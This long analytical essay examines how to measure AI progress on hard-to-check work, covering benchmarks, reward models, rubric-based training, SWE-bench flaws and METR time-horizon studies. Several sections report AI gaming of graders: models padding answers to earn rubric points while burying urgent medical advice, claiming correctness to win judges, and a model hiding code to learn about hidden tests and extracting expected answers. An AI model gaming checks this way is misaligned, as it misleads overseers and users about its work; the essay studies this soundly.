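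The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, gave a much lower estimate of models' ability than GDPval did. It consists of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small games. People compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is evidence only about the autumn of 2025. Much of the difference from GDPval comes from the projects, which were often long and required agents to work with video, sound and three-dimensional models. The index also gives no credit for work that a client would only partly accept.

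OpenAI still uses GDPval, and its launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra included what appears to be a second, internal version, thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He considers the charts somewhat selected. He says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is a commentator's impression, based partly on other users' mostly negative reactions. If he is right, a newer model's scores can rise even when it is worse than people expected at something hard to check. An evaluation that used another model as the grader might record that as progress.

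### Writing

People complain most about models' writing, where there is the least evidence about the rate of progress. In *AI #196*, his newsletter of late November 2026, thezvi writes that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at it. In the same issue, he reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The original proof had 17.4 million lines in the formal language Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A proof checker can confirm that the shorter version still proves the theorem, but there is no similar check for a novel that has been cut heavily.

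If both judgments are right, models are far better at mathematics than at writing, but this doesn't show that their writing has stopped improving. Readers' standards have risen since GPT-3, when the test was whether people could tell a model's article from a human one. Now readers ask whether the writing is good. A phrase that seemed elegant at first also becomes irritating once readers have seen it in many chatbot answers, so a model's writing could improve every year and still annoy them just as much.

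Long pieces of writing also take more time to judge. A reader can judge a paragraph in a minute but has to finish a novel to find out whether the ending follows from the beginning. By contrast, a program can test a long piece of code almost as easily as a short one.

The obvious way to measure the rate of progress in fiction is to have the same readers judge stories by models from 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, without telling them which is which. The models would all need the same prompts, and the readers should include people who have seen little AI writing, so that boredom with a familiar style isn't mistaken for low quality.

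### A comparison that would settle the question

The same design could work across fields. Researchers would choose several tasks in software, law, management and writing, run several generations of models on all of them, and ask experts to compare the results blindly. Experts would need to judge the software too, even though programs could score it, so that the grading method stays the same across fields. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles of how uneven a model's abilities are. One such profile records levels of ability, and a series of them with the same tasks and graders would give rates of progress.

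The analysis has to allow for unreliable judges, since they can make equal progress look unequal. Suppose the new model's work is truly better than the old one's in 75% of cases, both in software and in law. If the software judges are always right and the lawyers are right 70% of the time, the new model wins 75% of the software comparisons but only 60% of the legal ones (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). Researchers can correct for this if they know how accurate the judges are:

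true rate = (measured rate − 0.3) / 0.4

Several lawyers have to read the same memos to estimate that accuracy. The correction also multiplies chance errors by 2.5, so law needs about six times as many comparisons as software for the same precision. Detecting a ten-point difference between the fields takes at least 200 comparisons in software and 1,250 in law. At half an hour each and $200 an hour, the legal comparisons would cost $125,000 for each pair of models, which an AI company can afford far more easily than a university can.

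Win rates still don't provide a common unit for comparing progress across fields. An improvement that wins 75% of comparisons in law may not be the same size as one that wins 75% in software. Task length doesn't provide one either, because it doesn't always measure difficulty. METR gave up on estimating a time horizon for questions about videos after finding that models did only somewhat worse on hour-long videos than on two-minute ones.

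Human skill levels are a better way to compare progress across fields than benchmark scores. In each field, researchers could record when experts first preferred a model's work to a beginner's, and when they first preferred it to that of someone with ten years' experience. If models took two years to get from the first level to the second in software and six years in law, progress would be slower in law in a sense that lawyers and programmers could both understand. The result wouldn't depend on any benchmark's units, although researchers would have to decide who counts as a beginner in each profession.

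The comparison also has to include at least one hard-to-check field in which AI companies have invested heavily. Otherwise, slow progress may only reflect a lack of effort. Researchers have to test older models while they still can. When METR moved to its new test suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available.

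## Whether training on checkable tasks improves work that is hard to check

Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If training on programming and maths problems also makes models better at writing legal memos, models will improve in other fields without anyone having to find a way to check the work there. If it doesn't, each field needs its own training method.

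Suppose training doubles a model's time horizon in software six times in two years. With full transfer, another field's horizon also doubles six times, and the ratio of the software horizon to the other field's stays the same. If the other field gets half the benefit, its horizon doubles three times and the ratio grows eightfold. With no transfer, the ratio grows 64-fold.

### Checkers and reward models compared

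In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied both the prompts a model practised on and how its answers were scored, which usually change together. In two of their runs, a checker compared the model's final answer with a known one, using either competition maths problems or web questions mostly from science and engineering. In two others, a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, scored the whole response and had no answer key. These runs used either the same maths problems or chat prompts, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

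Each run used 5,000 prompts. The table gives results for two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have about 4 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The maths test is MATH500 and the code test is HumanEval. The open-ended test is Arena-Hard, where a larger model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4.

| Training | Qwen: maths | Qwen: code | Qwen: open-ended | Llama: maths | Llama: code | Llama: open-ended |
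|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 43.6 | 54.9 | 26.0 |
| Maths problems, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 46.8 | 56.7 | 27.2 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 25.0 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 47.8 | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 45.9 |

Training Llama on checkable tasks hardly improved its performance on open-ended ones. Its Arena-Hard score barely changed after training with the checkers, but rose by nearly 20 points after training with the reward model on chat prompts. The two methods did about equally well on most of the checkable tests.

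Training with the checkers more than doubled Qwen's Arena-Hard score, but some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer rather than from transfer. The starting model had not yet been trained as a chatbot, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran on until they hit the length limit. After training with the maths checker, only 3.2% did. Llama could already finish its answers because it had been through instruction training.

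More checkable questions might not have helped Qwen much more. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same starting model on 46 times as many web questions, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard. A larger Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same gap. It scored 66.9 and 69.0 when trained with the two checkers, and 85.1 when trained with chat prompts and the reward model.

Only models judged these answers. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead of chat training over training with maths checking fell from 15.2 points to 7.7 for the 4B model. The order stayed the same, but the reward model and both judges may all favour answers that a lawyer or a doctor wouldn't.

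The maths results fit the training explanation poorly. Qwen learned nearly as much maths from the chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned maths or statistics, as from maths problems with a checker. This is probably because the training was short, about three hours on eight processors, and mostly brought out skills the model already had. A thousand chat prompts produced more than half of the gain. On AIME, the competition with the hardest problems, training with the checker still led to a slightly higher score (14.3 against 11.7), and leading models now work on much harder problems.

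Developers can also combine checkers with reward models. Qwen reached 83.2 in maths and 80.3 on Arena-Hard after training first with the maths checker and then with the reward model. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a similar result, in which a mixture of checkers and rubrics did better than either alone.

### Transfer from mathematics

An earlier experiment is more encouraging about transfer from reinforcement learning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that did well at maths had not carried the gains to other fields. The training method predicted which ones had. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more of their gains than models trained on worked solutions.

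One study compared practice with a checker to imitation of solutions by training Qwen3-14B on the same maths problems both ways. On four tests outside maths and reasoning, practice with a checker raised the average score from 45.7 to 53.2. Imitation lowered it to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on whether the solutions included long reasoning.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer as a ratio:

transfer = average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain in maths

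For practice with a checker, this comes to 29%. Most of that comes from one test, CoQA, which consists of conversational questions about a passage. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the figure is about 5%. The score for following instructions, probably the most useful of the four skills in an office, rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

All four tests also measure accuracy, so they provide little evidence about work that needs expert judgment. *X-Reasoner* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that practice on maths questions improved a model's results on general-knowledge questions and on questions with images. Together with the coding gains in Yin and colleagues' runs, these results are fairly good evidence that training transfers from one checkable task to another, but much weaker evidence that it transfers to tasks like writing a legal memo.

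The largest model in these training experiments has 14 billion parameters, and transfer may be stronger in the much larger commercial models. But Claude's relative weakness in mathematics after heavy investment in coding suggests that transfer is incomplete even in those models.

### Reward models

If transfer is weak, progress on hard-to-check work depends on finding a score that can stand in for a checker. To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. The model then learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices:

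chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A lead of one point means people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without asking anyone. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, more training of this kind kept helping. On AlpacaEval 2, another open-ended test, which corrects for answer length, the 4B Qwen model scored 34.8 with 1,000 chat prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000.

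*RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that training against a reward model improves answers only up to a point and then makes them worse, as measured by a second model that served as the standard.

Part of the problem is random error in the scores. If each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and both vary equally, then on average error accounts for half of the amount by which an unusually high score exceeds the average. As with checkers, though, systematic error is the greater danger. For example, a reward model may score flattering answers too highly.

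### How padding earns points

A rubric breaks the score into parts that a developer can inspect. A person or, often, another model writes a rubric for each prompt. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the training program divides the points earned by the total available. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary checker is a rubric with one criterion.

Suppose a parent writes only that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has eight criteria worth one point each. Two concern urgency. The answer should ask the baby's age and say that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor at once. The other six concern care at home: fluids, light clothing, how to take a temperature, medicine, rashes and keeping a record. Under the stricter rule in the table's last column, a group of criteria earns its points only if the answer meets all of them.

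| Answer | Adding up the points | Points only for complete groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences that cover both urgent points | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| A long page on five of the home-care points, with the same two sentences at the end | 7 of 8 (88%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| The long page without the two sentences | 5 of 8 (63%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |

When the points are added up, padding the answer to a page more than triples its score, even though a frightened parent then has to read the whole page to find the important part. A page that omits the urgent advice also scores higher than the short answer, so training on these scores would teach the model to omit the advice if that were easier than getting it right.

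*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar result in a real experiment. After training with medical rubrics, a 4B Qwen model answered a message about a baby's fever with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text.

Across all the medical prompts, the model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria from physicians for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The cause was already visible before training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

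Shorter answers didn't solve the problem. A version that wrote 42% less scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria. Penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour kept the answers from getting worse only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

Grouping the criteria and adding a clause to each group describing a serious failure raised the score to 36.8. This is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, because points from one complete group can make up for a shortfall in another. In the example, a page that covered all six home-care points would score 75% under either rule.

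The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the physicians' criteria, and the size of the drop depends heavily on which model is the judge. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the score fell from 78.0 to 69.8. But scores fell with both judges, and also with a third from another company.

Rubrics worked much better for writing. Two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing to the original's in nearly every comparison, and its score on WritingBench rose from 49.2 to 64.6. The researchers don't know why writing didn't have the same problem. Human readers might be less impressed than the model judges, since many already complain about the style models have learned.

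Imitation did better than rubric training in medicine. A model trained on example answers scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, 12 points higher than before that training. This complicates Karpathy's view that imitation is the weaker method, at least when the alternative is a badly designed reward.

### Judges that give too much credit

Even a well-written rubric depends on the judge that applies it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies checked the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three checkers rejected.

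With the weaker judge, the share of false credit grew during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical tests, the model trained with the weaker judge stopped improving after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model kept improving to the end.

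The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as if they were stated, or passed answers just for being on the right topic. A better judge makes these mistakes less often but costs more to run, and each verdict requires a call to a large model, which takes much more computing time than a unit test.

An accurate judge also can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model, while models that graded without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which some aspects of quality fell as the total score rose.

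Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the rubric, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points. The second study's results suggest that both matter. Once someone had noticed that the rubric lacked a criterion for sticking to what the person asked, adding that single criterion raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2. Adding it to the grouped version raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1.

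Simple tricks can also raise a judge's scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned high scores partly by claiming to be correct. In one run, the judge gave full marks to all eight attempts on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric then gives the model nothing to learn from on those prompts, as with maths problems it always solves, even though some of the answers may still be poor.

Developers have several partial defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. It also compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between them is an early warning, but the researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

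### Rewarding a likely reference answer

A different approach needs no judge at all, only an example of a good answer. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning. The training program then calculates how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after that reasoning, and rewards reasoning that makes it more likely:

reward = log(probability of the reference answer, given the question and the reasoning)

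The logarithm is essential for long answers. Suppose a reference answer has 200 words, and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 after one line of reasoning and 0.55 after a better one. The whole answer then has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ after the first and 10⁻⁵² after the second. Both are so close to zero that a reward based on plain probability would be practically the same for each. Their natural logarithms, −139 and −120, are clearly different.

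In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested likelihood-based rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. In mathematics, these rewards worked about as well as right-or-wrong scores from a checker. The Qwen model's success rate on competition problems rose from 21.2% to 56.8% with likelihood-based rewards, compared with 55.9% for training with right-or-wrong scores.

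On long proofs and general instructions, the method only matched ordinary imitation of the reference answers, and the models nearly stopped reasoning. The Llama model's reasoning for each proof fell from an average of 474 tokens (words or parts of words) before training to about nine afterwards, including the formatting. At the start of training, shorter reasoning tended to make the reference answer more likely, so training favoured it. Rewarding longer reasoning kept it from shrinking this way but made the results worse.

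Computing power may partly explain this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a related method eventually did better than imitation on long answers, after about ten times as much training. Even then, the model would only learn to produce answers like the ones people had already written, so a legal memo with a better argument than the reference could receive a lower reward than a copy of the reference.

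Some methods need neither a judge nor a reference. Giannone and colleagues have a model produce many answers and keep the one whose final part it wrote with the least uncertainty. For engineering designs, this improved the result by 20% over a single attempt. This method only selects among answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that training a model on its own confidence can sharpen what it already knows but can't add anything new.

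### OpenAI's olympiad claim

The best-known claim of success with hard-to-check work also involved long proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade them. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said the team had developed new techniques that made language models much better at hard-to-verify tasks.

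The announcement didn't explain the techniques, so other researchers couldn't test them on other kinds of work. The rumoured "universal verifier" hasn't supplied the missing details. The techniques could be some version of the rubrics and judges above, made reliable by better models and far more computing power.

Olympiad proofs are also easier to grade reliably than most hard-to-check work. Grading one takes an expert a long time, but experts using a marking scheme usually agree on whether it is correct. In Wei's terms, a proof has an objective truth and lacks only a fast check. A stronger model can provide that check. When lawyers disagree about the quality of a legal memo, however, faster grading doesn't settle whose judgment the model should follow.

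## Whether high scores on software tests mean useful software work

Programmers can check a model's code with tests, but tests only approximate the judgment of the people who maintain and use the program, and those people often disagree with the results. Having tests therefore doesn't settle whose judgment a model should follow.

### From a bug report to a score

Each SWE-bench problem is built from an issue, which is a real bug report or feature request, and the change that the project's maintainers accepted to resolve it. Jimenez and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in October 2023, give the model the code from before that change and hide the tests. Brand and Denain explain that scoring uses two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code, so they check whether the model resolved the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions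 and check whether the model broke anything else.

The best model in the original study, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By early 2025 leading models resolved 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and by September 2026 the top score was 97.00%.

Models have clearly improved, but better harnesses and clearer problems account for part of the rise in scores. Claude 2 was tested on all 2,294 problems, before OpenAI's developers had screened out the unclear ones. It also had to write its change in a single attempt from selected parts of the code, while later models worked as agents that could explore the project and run it.

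### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

Brand and Denain had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed. They based this partly on the fact that maintainers had accepted a real fix for every issue. OpenAI counted at least 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500.

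Suppose the task in an issue is to make a function reject negative numbers, and the hidden test also checks for the exact error message the maintainers chose. A programmer could fix the bug and still fail the test by wording the message differently, while a model that has memorised the maintainers' fix would pass.

The 82 faulty problems make scores near 100% hard to interpret. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The leader in September solved 485 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have chosen the same solution as the maintainers, since a test that rejects some correct solutions still accepts others. It may also have remembered their solution. The leader's last 13 percentage points could therefore partly reflect familiarity with these projects, which wouldn't help a company whose code no model has seen.

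SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has similar faults, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI explains that people wrote the original issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) for other people, who often settled the details in a long discussion, so the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. Contributors also write tests to confirm one particular change, not to cover every way of solving the problem.

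A benchmark with many broken tasks can still rank models correctly. If 30% of tasks reject every model's solution, models that would otherwise score 90% and 80% will score 63% and 56%. The better model still ranks first, although the gap shrinks from ten points to seven. The ranking becomes unreliable once some models can pass the broken tasks by reproducing memorized answers.

### Code that passes but that maintainers wouldn't accept

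Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests by AI agents and say whether they would merge them into the project's main code. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 had written the code, which addressed 95 issues. Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

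Maintainers' decisions vary, just as law graders' marks do. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had in fact merged, without telling the reviewers who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%:

adjusted merge rate = share of the model's changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

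If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. Adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, so the 50% in the example could be from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have made the models look worse by comparison.

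METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some changes didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. This raised the benchmark score but was of little use to maintainers, who would still have had to clean up the code themselves. The next Claude model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which the test score does not measure.

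In an actual project, a rejected contributor reads the comments and tries again. The agents had only one attempt, so METR doesn't claim they were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. But METR made the review easier in one respect by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, which the agents had not been told to write. Even when METR counted any change that was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were roughly half their test scores.

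The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid solution for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI examined problems that models kept failing, whereas METR took a small sample. A change that fails a faulty test can also still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified can therefore reject good code from the strongest models and accept a lot of code from weaker ones that no maintainer wants.

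METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn merge rates rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the share that maintainers would reject may be quite different now.

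### When a model cheats

A maintainer who reads a change can see that it only appears to work, but an automatic score may count it as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

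METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also published results that count it in two other ways. The three methods would give different scores if, for example, a model solved two of ten long tasks honestly, failed two honestly and cheated on the other six.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
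| Discard those attempts | 2 of 4 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10 (80%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that is about 18 months of progress.

Each treatment is questionable. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows because it never had to. Counting it as success gives credit for something the task prohibited. Discarding the attempts left METR without any data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR had also timed people on very few of the suite's long tasks.

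METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a reasonable way to assess one model's risks, but because METR relied on the trend to judge how capable Sol is, Sol can't also count as evidence for the trend.

People who need working software would probably count cheating as failure too. They may face the same problem at work, since an agent that exploits a benchmark's tests may also exploit a company's tests. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

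### Benchmark horizons and real work

In his November 2026 essay, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do even when they don't cheat. He compares estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time on benchmarks and in work inside an AI company. By his calculation, the benchmark estimate is 33 times the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times the estimate for Google. He attributes part of the difference to benchmarks' bias towards clear-cut tasks.

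Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in his comparison from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR didn't measure them. The figures for real work come from OpenAI's November report on its research agents and the document Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare estimates for the same models. Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the companies' figures with 26.7 hours, the longest benchmark horizon he estimates for any model on 1 September.

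Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same internal figures, the matching benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours.

OpenAI's success rates offer a rough check on the 12 minutes. They cover tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, whose midpoints on a doubling scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through the two rates gives these horizons:

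| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, they are close to Naam's estimate, and they support his claim that the 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasters predicted, since it rose by less than a third in seven months. But the 50% horizon more than doubled over the same period, so anyone who chose that measure would conclude from the same report that models were quickly getting better at real work.

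Measuring at 80% success also makes the gap look larger than measuring at 50%. On METR's tasks in 2025, 50% horizons were about five times longer than 80% horizons. At that ratio, a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% would become 33 hours at 50%. That is about 15 times OpenAI's 50% horizon, compared with Naam's 33 times at 80%. The smaller gap would still matter for most purposes.

### Objections to Naam's comparison

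Naam addresses three objections in an addendum, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon, so an error of a few points would change Naam's ratio by less than a factor of two. To account for a factor of 33, the index would have to be about 25 points too high, which is more than the 20-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The conversion could be badly wrong at horizons that METR can't measure reliably, but it probably isn't wrong enough to remove the gap.

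Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

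This is evidence that Anthropic's agents do useful work, because it measures the whole company's progress rather than the number of tasks agents finish. It doesn't show that they are better than OpenAI's agents at messy tasks. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which Naam calls irresponsible.

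The third objection is that real work includes impossible tasks, which could explain much of the gap at 80%. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but researchers don't know in advance which of their ideas will fail or which requests lack a crucial file. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed 80% of the time overall, a model must then complete 94% of the possible ones. Using the curve METR found on its own tasks, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth, although the model is no worse. The 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon at all.

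A researcher who helped develop the time horizon had described the same effect in a January note published by METR (2026). If 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon to be zero.

Naam could reasonably reply that real work includes impossible requests. A good colleague notices a missing file and asks for it, whereas an agent may spend an hour producing something useless. But the 12 minutes then measures the whole working arrangement, including how well people choose and describe tasks.

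OpenAI and METR may also measure time differently. OpenAI's estimates may be for a researcher who knows the code, while METR times newcomers. If newcomers would take three times as long on the same work, a factor of three in Naam's ratio would come from this difference in measurement.

METR never claimed that benchmark horizons apply directly to real work. On its time horizons page, METR explains that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Witkin quotes other differences that Kwa and colleagues listed in their original paper: none of the tasks involve coordinating or competing with other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

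According to the January note, better benchmark design may not close the gap, because AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. To avoid overstating performance on real work, METR would have to build graded tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own. The training and measurement explanations are therefore compatible, since training on checkable tasks produces a real gain and tests made of similar tasks then exaggerate how far that gain extends.

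Naam's argument therefore counts most against people who use benchmark horizons to predict when AI will automate research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, implies horizons more than 110 times as long as those he finds at either company. Naam (2026) had made a similar case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay on whether AI could improve itself at a runaway pace. He also acknowledged there that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

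### How reliable an agent has to be

An agent doesn't need an 80% success rate to be useful. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes b hours. If the person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails, delegating saves time on average when

b < p × T

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours. At that rate, trying an agent on a three-hour task is worthwhile if briefing it and checking its work take less than about 83 minutes. Good tests shorten the checking, so an agent with a modest success rate is more useful in software than in work that somebody has to read closely. Infobae reports that the average OpenAI researcher's agent use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, which suggests that the researchers can tolerate many failures. But OpenAI pays much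 less for its agents than an outside customer would, so this is little evidence of whether the work is worth that sum.

Automation requires a much higher success rate when mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. METR's January note estimates that some tasks aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate. It adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

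Task length may not even be a good predictor of which paid jobs a model can do. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the model's success rate, although higher-priced jobs should usually take an engineer longer. According to METR's note, the reason is still unclear.

### What programmers produce

Some people prefer to judge AI by its effects on the economy rather than by test scores. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* attributes this approach to people who see AI as a normal technology, and uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's and Epoch AI's trends. In software, the closest equivalent is to count what programmers produce.

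A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline level. This is a large increase in activity, but a pull request is only a proposed change. If maintainers had accepted 80% of proposals before and 40% afterwards, they would have merged only about 5% more code. METR's merge study makes such a drop a realistic concern, and METR thinks the study also makes the slowdown of experienced programmers in its early-2025 trial slightly less surprising.

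Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. There was no corresponding rise in downloads.

One interpretation is that much of the extra code is worthless. But the same numbers could arise if all of it were good. Suppose writing code used to take 36% of the work behind a release, and designing, reviewing and testing took the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the time per release falls to

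0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

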